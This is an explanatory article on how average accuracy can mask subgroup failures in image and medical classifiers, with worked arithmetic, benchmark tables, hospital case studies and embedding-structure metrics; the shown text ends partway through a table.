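# How overall accuracy hides subgroup failures in learned representations

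## Feature extractors, embeddings and subgroups

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Developers usually judge it by its overall accuracy, the share of test pictures it classifies correctly. A classifier can have very high overall accuracy and still fail on a small, recognisable group of pictures. The cause often lies in the numbers the model computes from the picture before it picks a class, which are called a learned representation, or an embedding. Similar failures occur with sound, text and medical scans.

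### From a picture to a predicted class

A computer stores a photograph of a duck on a pond as a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values for red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, that makes 150,528 numbers. Each number alone carries almost no information about whether the photograph shows a duck. Shifting the duck slightly to the left changes many of the numbers, even though the photograph still shows a duck on a pond.

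A neural network passes this grid through a long series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the layers before the last one end in a list of 2,048 numbers. That list is the *embedding* of the photograph, and the layers that produce it make up the *feature extractor*. All possible lists of that length form the *embedding space*, in which each photograph is a single point. (Papers also call the feature extractor an encoder or featurizer, and the embedding a last-layer representation.)

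The rest of the network is the *classifier head*, usually one linear layer. It computes a score for each class from the embedding z as Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, and predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, the points where the scores are equal form a flat boundary, which would be a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The duck's embedding falls on the waterbird side, so the output is "waterbird".

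Ordinary training adjusts the feature extractor and the head together to lower the average error over a set of labelled pictures. This is called empirical risk minimisation. The head receives only the embedding, not the pixels, so two pictures with the same embedding get the same prediction, however different they look to a person.

### Distance, and why embeddings get reused

Embeddings are points, so one can measure the distance between them. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, while cosine distance compares only their directions from the origin. The points (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a Euclidean distance of 5, but their cosine distance is 0 because they lie in the same direction from the origin.

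A short distance suggests that two inputs are similar, but doesn't show in what respect. The duck image's nearest neighbours might be images of other ducks or of other ponds.

Distances make an embedding useful well beyond the task that produced it. You can search a collection by finding the nearest points, cluster it by finding clumps, or fit a new head for a new task with very few labels. For example, Perch 2.0 is a sound model trained mostly on birds and on almost no marine mammals. It turns a five-second clip into 1,536 numbers. In *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025) fitted small linear classifiers to these unchanged numbers. With 16 labelled recordings per class, the classifiers told five populations of killer whale apart with a score of 0.945, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

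They also tried an older model built for whales. Its own classification scores reached only 0.612 on their killer whale and humpback recordings, while a new head fitted to its embeddings reached 0.954. So a poor result from a complete classifier doesn't necessarily mean that the embedding is poor.

Conversely, a flaw in an embedding carries over to the tasks that use it. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted such a flaw by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and training a network on the result. They then froze the feature extractor and fitted new heads for other tasks, whose training pictures contained no squares. Adding the square to a test picture still made the new classifiers err. Spreading squares evenly across the new training data did not fully fix this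 while the features stayed frozen, but it did when they let every layer change.

In a less artificial experiment, a network was trained to tell old faces from young ones on a set with too many older men and younger women. Even after being refitted to a set balanced by age and gender, it was still biased towards classifying men as old.

Medical models show the same problem without anyone planting it. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten models that embed microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, and the stain is visible in the image. For nine of the ten models, the 50 nearest neighbours of an image shared its medical centre more often than its cancer type. The paper also examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each image the majority label of its nearest neighbours.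 In the worst model, the closest neighbours responsible for a wrong answer came from the same centre as the image in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

This kind of inheritance is a risk, but it does not always happen. *From Global to Local* (2025) examined whether social biases passed from CLIP models, which embed images and text in a shared space, to systems built on them, and did not find consistent transfer. The paper suggests this is because later training with a frozen language model pulled the embedding spaces together. Their average similarity rose from 0.940 to 0.994. The risk is probably greatest when only the head is new, which is the form of reuse that takes the least compute and effort.

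### Classes, subgroups and two kinds of accuracy

A *class* is one of the answers a classifier can give, such as "waterbird". A *subgroup* is a set of inputs that share an attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land, whether or not anyone has labelled that attribute. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls a subgroup a "slice", and *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) uses "subclass" for a subgroup within one class.

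Both papers use the example of chest X-rays, where the class is "collapsed lung" and the important subgroup is collapsed lungs without a chest drain. A drain is a common treatment, so the patients without one are mostly those not yet treated, and a classifier that relies on the drain tends to miss them. Researchers call it *hidden stratification* when a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently.

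The drain is a case of *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give more familiar examples in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Most ImageNet pictures of butterflies also show flowers, and most pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show the angler holding it up. A network can classify many tench pictures correctly by detecting a person holding something, but that cue doesn't help when the tench is in the water. Subgroups can also fail because they are rare, have more labelling mistakes than the rest of the data, or look like another class.

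*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among a stated set of subgroups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its overall accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On a second task, recognising blond hair, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Someone has to list the subgroups first, so a subgroup that nobody thought of can't lower the worst-group figure, however badly the model does on it.

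### Three test datasets

Those two tasks come from Waterbirds and CelebA, the usual benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one set of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

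CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. The task is to decide whether the hair is blond, and gender is the attribute that correlates with the answer. About 6% of the blond faces in the training set are male. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts for both datasets:

| Dataset | Subgroup | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
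| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

In Waterbirds, the shortcut works for both backgrounds, and a rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the training set correctly. In CelebA, it works mainly for men. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so predicting "not blond" for a man is nearly always right. About a quarter of the women are blond, so knowing that someone is a woman helps very little in predicting hair color.

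The test sets differ too. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute overall accuracy by weighting each subgroup by its share of the *training* set. Their 97.3% is the accuracy for a population in which 95% of birds appear on their usual background. CelebA's test set remains imbalanced, and its worst-group accuracy can depend on just 180 pictures of blond men, so one picture changes it by more than half a percentage point.

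Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, checked whether a benchmark produces unequal subgroup accuracies under ordinary training, separates good remedies from bad ones, and agrees with other benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA both do well on these tests. However, how well a remedy works on one correlates only mildly with how well it works on the other, so a result on Waterbirds is weak evidence about how a remedy will perform on CelebA's face images.

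Another drawback of Waterbirds is that its images are composites of birds pasted onto backgrounds. *SpurLens* (2025) tested multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, on the dataset without first training them on it. All of them did noticeably worse when the background did not match the bird, but the paper notes that the unnatural look of the images may also hurt such models' performance. The dataset is still used, for instance in *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations.

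The last dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small pictures in ten equally large classes, with no rare subgroup and no planted shortcut. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes into five: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. The pairing follows the order of the class numbers and has no meaning. Training on the five labels doesn't require a network to tell an airplane from a dog, but the experimenters can use the original labels to check whether the embedding still separates them.

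### Mixed-in, isolated and merged subgroups

In a two-dimensional embedding space drawn on paper, the head's boundary might be a vertical line down the middle, with a large cloud of circles (one class) on the left and a large cloud of crosses (the other class) on the right. Nearly every point is on the correct side, so overall accuracy is very high.

A dozen more circles scattered among the crosses would be a *mixed-in subgroup*, meaning that most of their near neighbours belong to another class. No straight line on the paper could group them with the other circles without misplacing many crosses. Waterbirds on land come close to this picture. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) drew a two-dimensional map of Waterbirds embeddings after ordinary training, and the points separated more by background than by bird. Some separation by bird remained, however, and points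 that look mixed on a flat map may still be separable in 2,048 dimensions, along a direction that the map does not show.

Suppose instead that the dozen circles sit in a tight clump to the right of the line, with blank paper between them and the crosses. This is an *isolated subgroup*. Each circle's neighbours are other circles, so the feature extractor has kept the subgroup distinct, but the line puts it on the same side as the crosses. Sohoni and colleagues give a mathematical example in which each of two classes consists of one common and one rare cloud of points. As the rare clouds' share of the data shrinks, an ordinarily trained linear classifier's accuracy on them falls towards zero, even though a different straight line would classify almost every point correctly.

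In the remaining case, there are no stray circles, and the big cloud on the left is an even mix of filled and hollow circles. These are *merged subgroups*, subgroups of one class whose embeddings are nearly indistinguishable. Yang and colleagues found an example by training a network on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, an image dataset that divides those classes into 100 finer ones. Within a broad class of vehicles, the embeddings of bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, while those of buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from them.

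Sohoni and colleagues give a short argument that connects these pictures to accuracy. A prediction depends only on the embedding, so if two subgroups of a class have the same distribution in the embedding space, the model must be equally accurate on both. If the model does worse on one of them, a larger share of it must lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the two subgroups must be separable to some degree. The argument is sound, but it only shows that a failing subgroup can be partly separated from the rest of its own class. It doesn't show whether the subgroup is isolated or mixed in with the class it gets confused with.

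A mixed-in or isolated subgroup lowers accuracy on the present task, though only slightly if the subgroup is small. Merged subgroups need not lower it. A classifier that only has to output "vehicle" is no less accurate if it confuses bicycles with motorcycles, and no test that uses the broad labels will reveal the confusion. Any harm comes when someone reuses the embedding for a task that needs the distinction. Burns and colleagues tested their embeddings once with every killer whale under a single label and once with the five populations labeled separately. An embedding that had merged the populations could have done well on the first test even though it couldn't tell them apart in the second.

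## How an average score hides a failing subgroup

### The arithmetic of an average

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on the subgroups. Suppose every test input belongs to exactly one subgroup. If subgroup 1 has a share p₁ of the inputs and an accuracy a₁, and so on up to subgroup n, then the overall accuracy is

A = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ.

Errors add up in the same way: the overall error rate e is the sum of each subgroup's share times its error rate. None of these terms can be negative, so no single one can be larger than e. A subgroup with share p and error rate r therefore satisfies p × r ≤ e, and since an error rate can't exceed 1,

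r ≤ min(1, e/p).

A classifier with 95% overall accuracy misclassifies 5% of its inputs. If all of those errors fall in one subgroup, the error rate there is 25% for a subgroup that makes up 20% of the inputs, 50% for one that makes up 10%, and 100% for one that makes up 5%. The classifier can also be wrong on every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of the inputs, and those mistakes would be only a fifth of its errors.

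The rarest combinations in Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the usual benchmarks, each make up about 1% of the pictures. Waterbirds on land are 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds. If a classifier got all such birds wrong, the training-weighted accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues report would fall by 1.2 percentage points. Blond men are 180 of the 19,962 test pictures in CelebA, so failing on all of them would lower accuracy by 0.9 points. A developer comparing two models could easily mistake a gap of that size for noise.

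The average score depends on the number of errors, not on whether a subgroup's points are isolated or mixed in with others. Merged subgroups affect the score only if the confusion causes an error on the labels in use.

The bound gives the highest error rate a subgroup could have, and the actual rate may be much lower. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a way to estimate the actual worst case, which is the highest average error over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data. If any set of inputs counts as a subpopulation, the worst one contains as many of the classifier's mistakes as possible, and its error rate is min(1, e/α). This rate is the same for every classifier with the same overall accuracy, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

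Li and colleagues therefore let the user choose attributes, such as age and race, and consider only subpopulations that depend on those attributes. They estimate the expected error for each combination of attributes, rank the combinations, and average the error over the worst-ranked share α of the population. Suppose 80% of patients are young with an error rate of 3%, 15% are middle-aged with 8%, and 5% are old with 28%. The overall error rate is 5%. The worst 5% of patients by age have an error rate of 28%, and the worst 10% have 18%. The bound would allow rates as high as 100% and 50%.

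The calculation also works in reverse, from an acceptable error rate to a subpopulation size. If the highest acceptable error rate is 20%, every age-based subpopulation larger than about 8% of the patients in this example meets it. The result depends on which attributes define the subpopulations. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues found large differences between combinations of age and race that neither attribute showed alone.

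### When the mix of subgroups changes

Overall accuracy weights each subgroup by its share of the test set, so it can change while the model stays the same. A classifier with 98% accuracy on common cases and 60% on rare ones has an overall accuracy of 96.1% if 5% of the cases are rare, but 86.6% if 30% are. Biostatisticians call this effect spectrum bias. A diagnostic test can perform differently in two clinics because the clinics see different patients.

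Changing the mix of common and rare cases can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose one model has 97% accuracy on common cases and 60% on rare ones, while another has 94% and 85%. If 5% of cases are rare, the first model has the higher overall accuracy, at 95.2% versus 93.6%. If 30% are rare, the second model's is higher, at 91.3% versus 85.9%. The order switches when rare cases reach about 11% of the total.

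*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured these effects on 15 language models. It used four sampling rules to draw 1,000-question tests with different mixes of subjects. A model's accuracy varied between rules by an average of 3.4 points in English and almost 5 in Korean. In 29.5% of model pairs, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on art and sports questions.

*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) also found significant shifts in accuracy after rebalancing benchmarks whose overall scores represented their subdomains poorly. But the experiment removed more questions from those benchmarks than from the others, which might explain part of the difference.

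A more surprising reversal occurs when two models face different mixes. In this invented example, each model is tested at its own hospital:

| | Easy cases correct | Hard cases correct | All cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, hospital 1 | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) |
| Model B, hospital 2 | 294 of 300 (98%) | 490 of 700 (70%) | 784 of 1,000 (78.4%) |

Model B is more accurate on both easy and hard cases, yet its overall accuracy is 13 points lower. This is *Simpson's paradox*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association between two variables that appears, vanishes or changes direction when one divides a population into subpopulations.

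As *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains, the reversal happens because the group sizes differ between the two sides. Hospital 2 has far more hard cases. On a shared test set, each subgroup's share is the same for every model, so a model with higher accuracy in every subgroup must also have higher overall accuracy. This doesn't hold for every metric. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) points out that a model can have a better average score per sample and still do worse when the same metric is computed over the whole dataset at once.

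### Hidden stratification in medical images

The term "hidden stratification" comes from Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They noted that medical datasets have coarse labels, such as a "lung cancer" label that covers both solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. They suspected that a model may perform poorly on a subgroup because the subgroup is rare, its labels are less accurate, its visual signs are subtle, or the model relies on a spurious correlation.

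They also described three ways to measure the problem. In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels them in the test set. This gives clear figures, but only for the subgroups on the list. In *error auditing*, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less labelling, but the expert has to notice the pattern, and a rare subgroup may contribute too few mistakes to form one. In *algorithmic measurement*, a method such as clustering proposes subgroups, which a person then reviews. This works only if the subgroup is separable in the features the algorithm uses.

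**Hip fractures.** Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used schema completion on an existing model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.994. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A radiologist labelled the fractures by location and appearance. The number of misses below follows from the published sensitivity, the share of real fractures that the model detects:

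| Location of fracture | Fractures | Sensitivity | Misses (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcapital | 169 | 0.987 | 2 |
| Cervical | 81 | 0.911 | 7 |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 0.957 | 1 |
| All fractures, including those with no location listed | 643 | 0.981 | 12 |

Cervical fractures (here, fractures through the neck of the thigh bone) are 13% of the cases but about 7 of the 12 misses. The model missed 9% of them. Given the overall miss rate of 1.9%, their miss rate could have been as high as 15% under the bound. Sensitivity was also low, at 0.900, for the 38 fractures the radiologist described as subtle. Both differences from the overall figure were statistically significant, although a single miss among the 38 subtle fractures changes their sensitivity by more than two and a half percentage points.

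Rarity alone doesn't explain the pattern. Subtrochanteric fractures were rarer than cervical ones, and the model found a larger share of them.

**Bones and joints.** Rarity explains even less in MURA, a set of arm and hand X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal hardware such as screws and plates, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Yet degenerative disease was more common than hardware, appearing in 43% of the abnormal cases compared with 11%.

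The labels were less accurate for degenerative disease than for hardware. A radiologist's review found that 85% of the images with hardware had the label "abnormal", compared with only 60% of those with degenerative disease. The signs of degenerative disease are also subtle, so the experiment can't show how much of the performance gap comes from the labels. The paper suggests that radiologists tend to leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which makes the labels worse. It describes this failure as unlikely to matter much to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

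The failure on collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) is more serious. The model was a public reproduction of a well-known chest X-ray classifier, and the dataset, CXR14, contains 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. During an error audit, a radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

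Eighty percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflects patients doctors had already treated. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, but a treated one is usually harmless. A hospital using the model to find untreated patients would be relying on it where it performs worst.

The drain may not be the whole explanation. Images with drains were also more common and, the paper suggests, better labelled. A collapse small enough to leave undrained may also be harder to see. The overall AUC did not reveal the gap, whatever its cause.

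**Finding the subgroups by clustering.** Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried clustering the network's features for the test images of one class, using k-means, which divides points into k compact clusters. For each k from 2 to 5, they took the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The method failed on MURA, where hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, and degenerative disease appeared in 12% and 8%. The network had a low AUC on degenerative disease, but its clusters barely separated those images from the rest.

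The problem is now a standard concern in medical AI. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, still lists hidden stratification among the main sources of error behind high AUCs.

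Separate scores can mislead too when subgroups overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* studied models that classify mammogram patches and accounted for the relationships among race, age, breast density and imaging features. Architectural distortion, a disruption of the normal pattern of breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Race and breast density had no significant association with misses, although density did affect false alarms.

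### Accuracy on the line

Averages can also hide a failure in comparisons of many models. Researchers often train models on data from one source and test them on data from another, such as a different hospital. Accuracy on new examples from the original source is called *in-distribution* accuracy, and accuracy on examples from the other source is called *out-of-distribution* accuracy.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted accuracy on data from a new distribution against accuracy on data from the training distribution for more than 3,000 models, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a rising straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.5% of the variation. These models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers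 to large neural networks, and changing their size or training time moved them along the same line.

This suggested that a developer could improve a model's performance on new data just by improving it on familiar data. If models gained accuracy by exploiting spurious correlations, we would expect the more accurate models to do worse on new data. Many researchers therefore took the line as evidence that such correlations are rare in practice.

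Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On tissue slides from a hospital not seen in training, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that, on some datasets, out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises when the set of models is more varied. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can produce this inverse relationship.

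Overall accuracy on new data can also rise with in-distribution accuracy while accuracy on a subgroup falls. Suppose three models have in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90%. On 70% of the new data they score 70%, 80% and 90%, and on the other 30% they score 60%, 50% and 40%. Their overall scores on the new data still rise, from 67% to 71% to 75%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such hidden parts with a method called OODSelect (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025). They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model classified correctly. They then fixed a subset size S and gave each example a weight between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusted the weights to minimise the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples, with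 a penalty to keep the sum of the weights close to S.

The method used one set of models to choose the examples and a separate set to measure the final correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset that met this threshold in each dataset. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

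| Data from the new source | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
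| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The correlation often reversed more strongly in smaller subsets. It was −0.83 with 50,000 chest X-rays (70% of the total) and −0.99 with 10,000. The paper gives two values for the subset of 55,000, −0.46 in its full results and −0.60 in a figure.

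Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outlying models don't cause the reversals. Their rank correlations support this for the chest X-rays, the comments and the wildlife photographs. But for hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation is positive, so the reversal there seems to depend on a minority of models with extreme scores.

News coverage made the result sound stronger. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, who co-wrote the paper, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the reversed subsets. But a correlation of −0.3 or −0.46 means that models that do better on average tend to do somewhat worse on those subsets, which is a weaker claim than that the best model does worst.

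### Whether an optimised subset is a real subgroup

An optimiser that can choose freely among 71,433 X-rays might find a meaningless reversal. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) describes how someone could split data to reverse a conclusion as strongly as possible, then invent a description of the parts. It also suggests that the same method could be used legitimately to discover an important group that nobody had recognised.

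Salaudeen and colleagues give several reasons to think the reversal is real. It holds for models that weren't used to choose the examples. On the chest X-rays it also holds, though less strongly, when the two sets of models come from different network families. Subsets chosen separately at different sizes overlap more than random subsets would. The method also can't always find a strong reversal, since on the sketches it found only a small, weak one.

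The selected examples aren't simply the hardest ones. Random subsets kept a clearly positive correlation in nearly all cases, while the most frequently misclassified examples usually had a correlation near zero. An example that every model gets wrong can't be used to tell good models from bad ones. There were exceptions, such as a correlation of −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays, so difficulty and reversal may overlap somewhat.

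These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of the particular models. They are weaker evidence that the selected inputs share an attribute, because the final measurement used new models but the same examples that the optimiser had selected. Showing that the subset reflects a real attribute would require a rule that picks out new examples with the same reversal.

The chest X-rays come closest, because they have medical and demographic records. The category "Pleural Other", which covers certain conditions of the lung's lining, applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The selected images also differed from the full set in the proportions for sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences are statistically significant, but seven percentage points is far too small a gap for "Pleural Other" to define the subset.

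Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the selected photographs differed from the training images. Some answers for the wildlife pictures were plausible, such as frost, motion blur and glare. One answer for VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic", although that dataset contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions were unreliable, and argue that people may be unable to see or name some spurious features.

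Distance in an embedding space didn't identify the subsets either. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the new examples farthest from the training data in CLIP's embedding space, the correlation often stayed positive. The better models can still be right about an example that is far from the training data.

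## Measuring global and local structure in an embedding

Accuracy depends only on which side of the classifier's boundary each embedding falls. Scores based on the distances between embeddings can sometimes show that a subgroup is misplaced even when it causes too few mistakes to notice. Scores of *global structure* describe the relative positions of large sets of points, such as whole classes, while scores of *local structure* describe which points are close neighbours. Both kinds are usually averages over all points, which limits what they can show about a small subgroup.

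### Three meanings of "local"

Researchers use "local" in three ways, and a result about one may not hold for the others. It usually refers to small neighbourhoods, such as a point's 10 nearest neighbours.

Local structure can also refer to a finer partition nested inside a coarse one. In *DREAMS*, Kury, Kobak and Damrich (2025) describe a collection of mouse brain cells with three broad classes (excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons and non-neurons) that contain 122 cell types. They call the layout of the broad classes global structure and the separation of the cell types local structure. But the collection has almost 24,000 cells, or nearly 200 per type on average, so two types can be well separated while the order of neighbours inside each one is badly scrambled.

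Finally, "local" can refer to one region of the space, such as the area around the waterbirds photographed on land. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that an embedding's quality can vary between regions, which a single score for the whole embedding doesn't show.

Nearby points in an embedding can share a class even when the embedding's clusters don't match the classes. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, found this in the middle layers of iGPT, an image-generating network trained without labels. An image's close neighbours tended to belong to the same class, but the dense clusters of points did not correspond to classes. In ResNet152, which was trained with labels, the clusters did correspond to classes. Animals separated from objects first, at layer 97,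 and the final classes emerged around layer 140.

The three kinds of subgroup failure affect the embedding's structure differently. A mixed-in subgroup has the wrong neighbours in one region, merged subgroups are not separated from each other, and an isolated subgroup has orderly neighbourhoods but lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

### Scores of global structure

The simplest global score compares the distance between classes with the spread inside them. Suppose class c has n_c points with their centre at μ_c, and the centre of all the points is μ. The between-class scatter is

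S_B = Σ_c n_c ‖μ_c − μ‖²,

and the within-class scatter S_W is the sum of every point's squared distance from the centre of its own class. The ratio S_B / S_W is 0 when all the class centres coincide, and it has no upper limit. Class collapse, the shrinking of each class towards a single point during training, raises the ratio regardless of what happens to the subgroups.

The *silhouette* makes a similar comparison for each point. Let a be a point's average distance to the other members of its class, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other class. Its silhouette is

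s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The silhouette of a point ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the point is closer, on average, to another class than to its own. Researchers usually report the mean over all points. De Bodt and colleagues note that distances between points tend to be similar in spaces with many dimensions. A point's average distance to its own class is then nearly equal to its average distance to the nearest other class, which brings the silhouette close to 0 even for classes that a flat boundary could separate.

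Another approach is to cluster the embeddings without using the labels, for example with k-means, and then check how well the clusters match the classes. *Normalised mutual information* (NMI) is

NMI = 2I / (H_class + H_cluster).

H is entropy, the uncertainty about which class or cluster a random point belongs to, and I is how much knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the class. NMI is 0 when the clusters provide no information about the classes and 1 when the two partitions are identical.

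The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) counts pairs of points instead. Let R be the number of pairs that share both a class and a cluster, P the number that share a class, Q the number that share a cluster, and T the number of all pairs. If the clusters were random but had the same sizes, the expected value of R would be E = PQ/T. The index is

ARI = (R − E) / ((P + Q)/2 − E).

It is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random clusters.

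A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on frozen embeddings. Its score, the accuracy on held-out examples, measures how well a flat boundary can separate the classes.

### Scores of local structure

*Neighbour purity* is the share of a point's k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point. If labels were unrelated to position, a class's expected purity would be roughly its share of the data. The choice of k matters for small groups. In a cluster of 30 points, however compact, each point has only 29 possible neighbours from its own cluster, so with k = 50 its purity can't exceed 58% unless other points with the same label are nearby.

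Other local scores compare two spaces that contain the same points, such as a full embedding and a compressed copy. *Neighbour recall* is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours in the first space that are still among its k nearest in the second:

Q(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_k(i) ∩ N′_k(i)| / k,

where N_k(i) and N′_k(i) are the two sets of neighbours of point i. The same formula can compare how two different models embed the same inputs, although researchers dispute what such comparisons show.

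Neighbour recall treats all lost neighbours alike, whether they have moved slightly or to the other side of the space. *Trustworthiness* and *continuity* take the size of the error into account. Trustworthiness considers false neighbours, which are among a point's k nearest in the second space but not in the first:

T(k) = 1 − 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r − k).

The sum covers every false neighbour of every point, and r is the false neighbour's rank by distance in the first space. With k = 10, a false neighbour that ranked 11th in the first space adds 1 to the sum, while one that ranked 500th adds 490. Continuity uses the same formula for lost neighbours, which are among the k nearest in the first space but not in the second. For these, r is the rank in the second space. Both scores are 1 when the neighbourhoods match exactly.

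A global score can also compare two spaces. Kury and colleagues measure the distances between 1,000 random points in both spaces and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

| Score | What it describes | Labels needed? | Compares two spaces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter ratio | Distance between classes relative to their spread | Yes | No |
| Silhouette | The same, point by point | Yes | No |
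| NMI and ARI | Match between clusters and classes | Yes | No |
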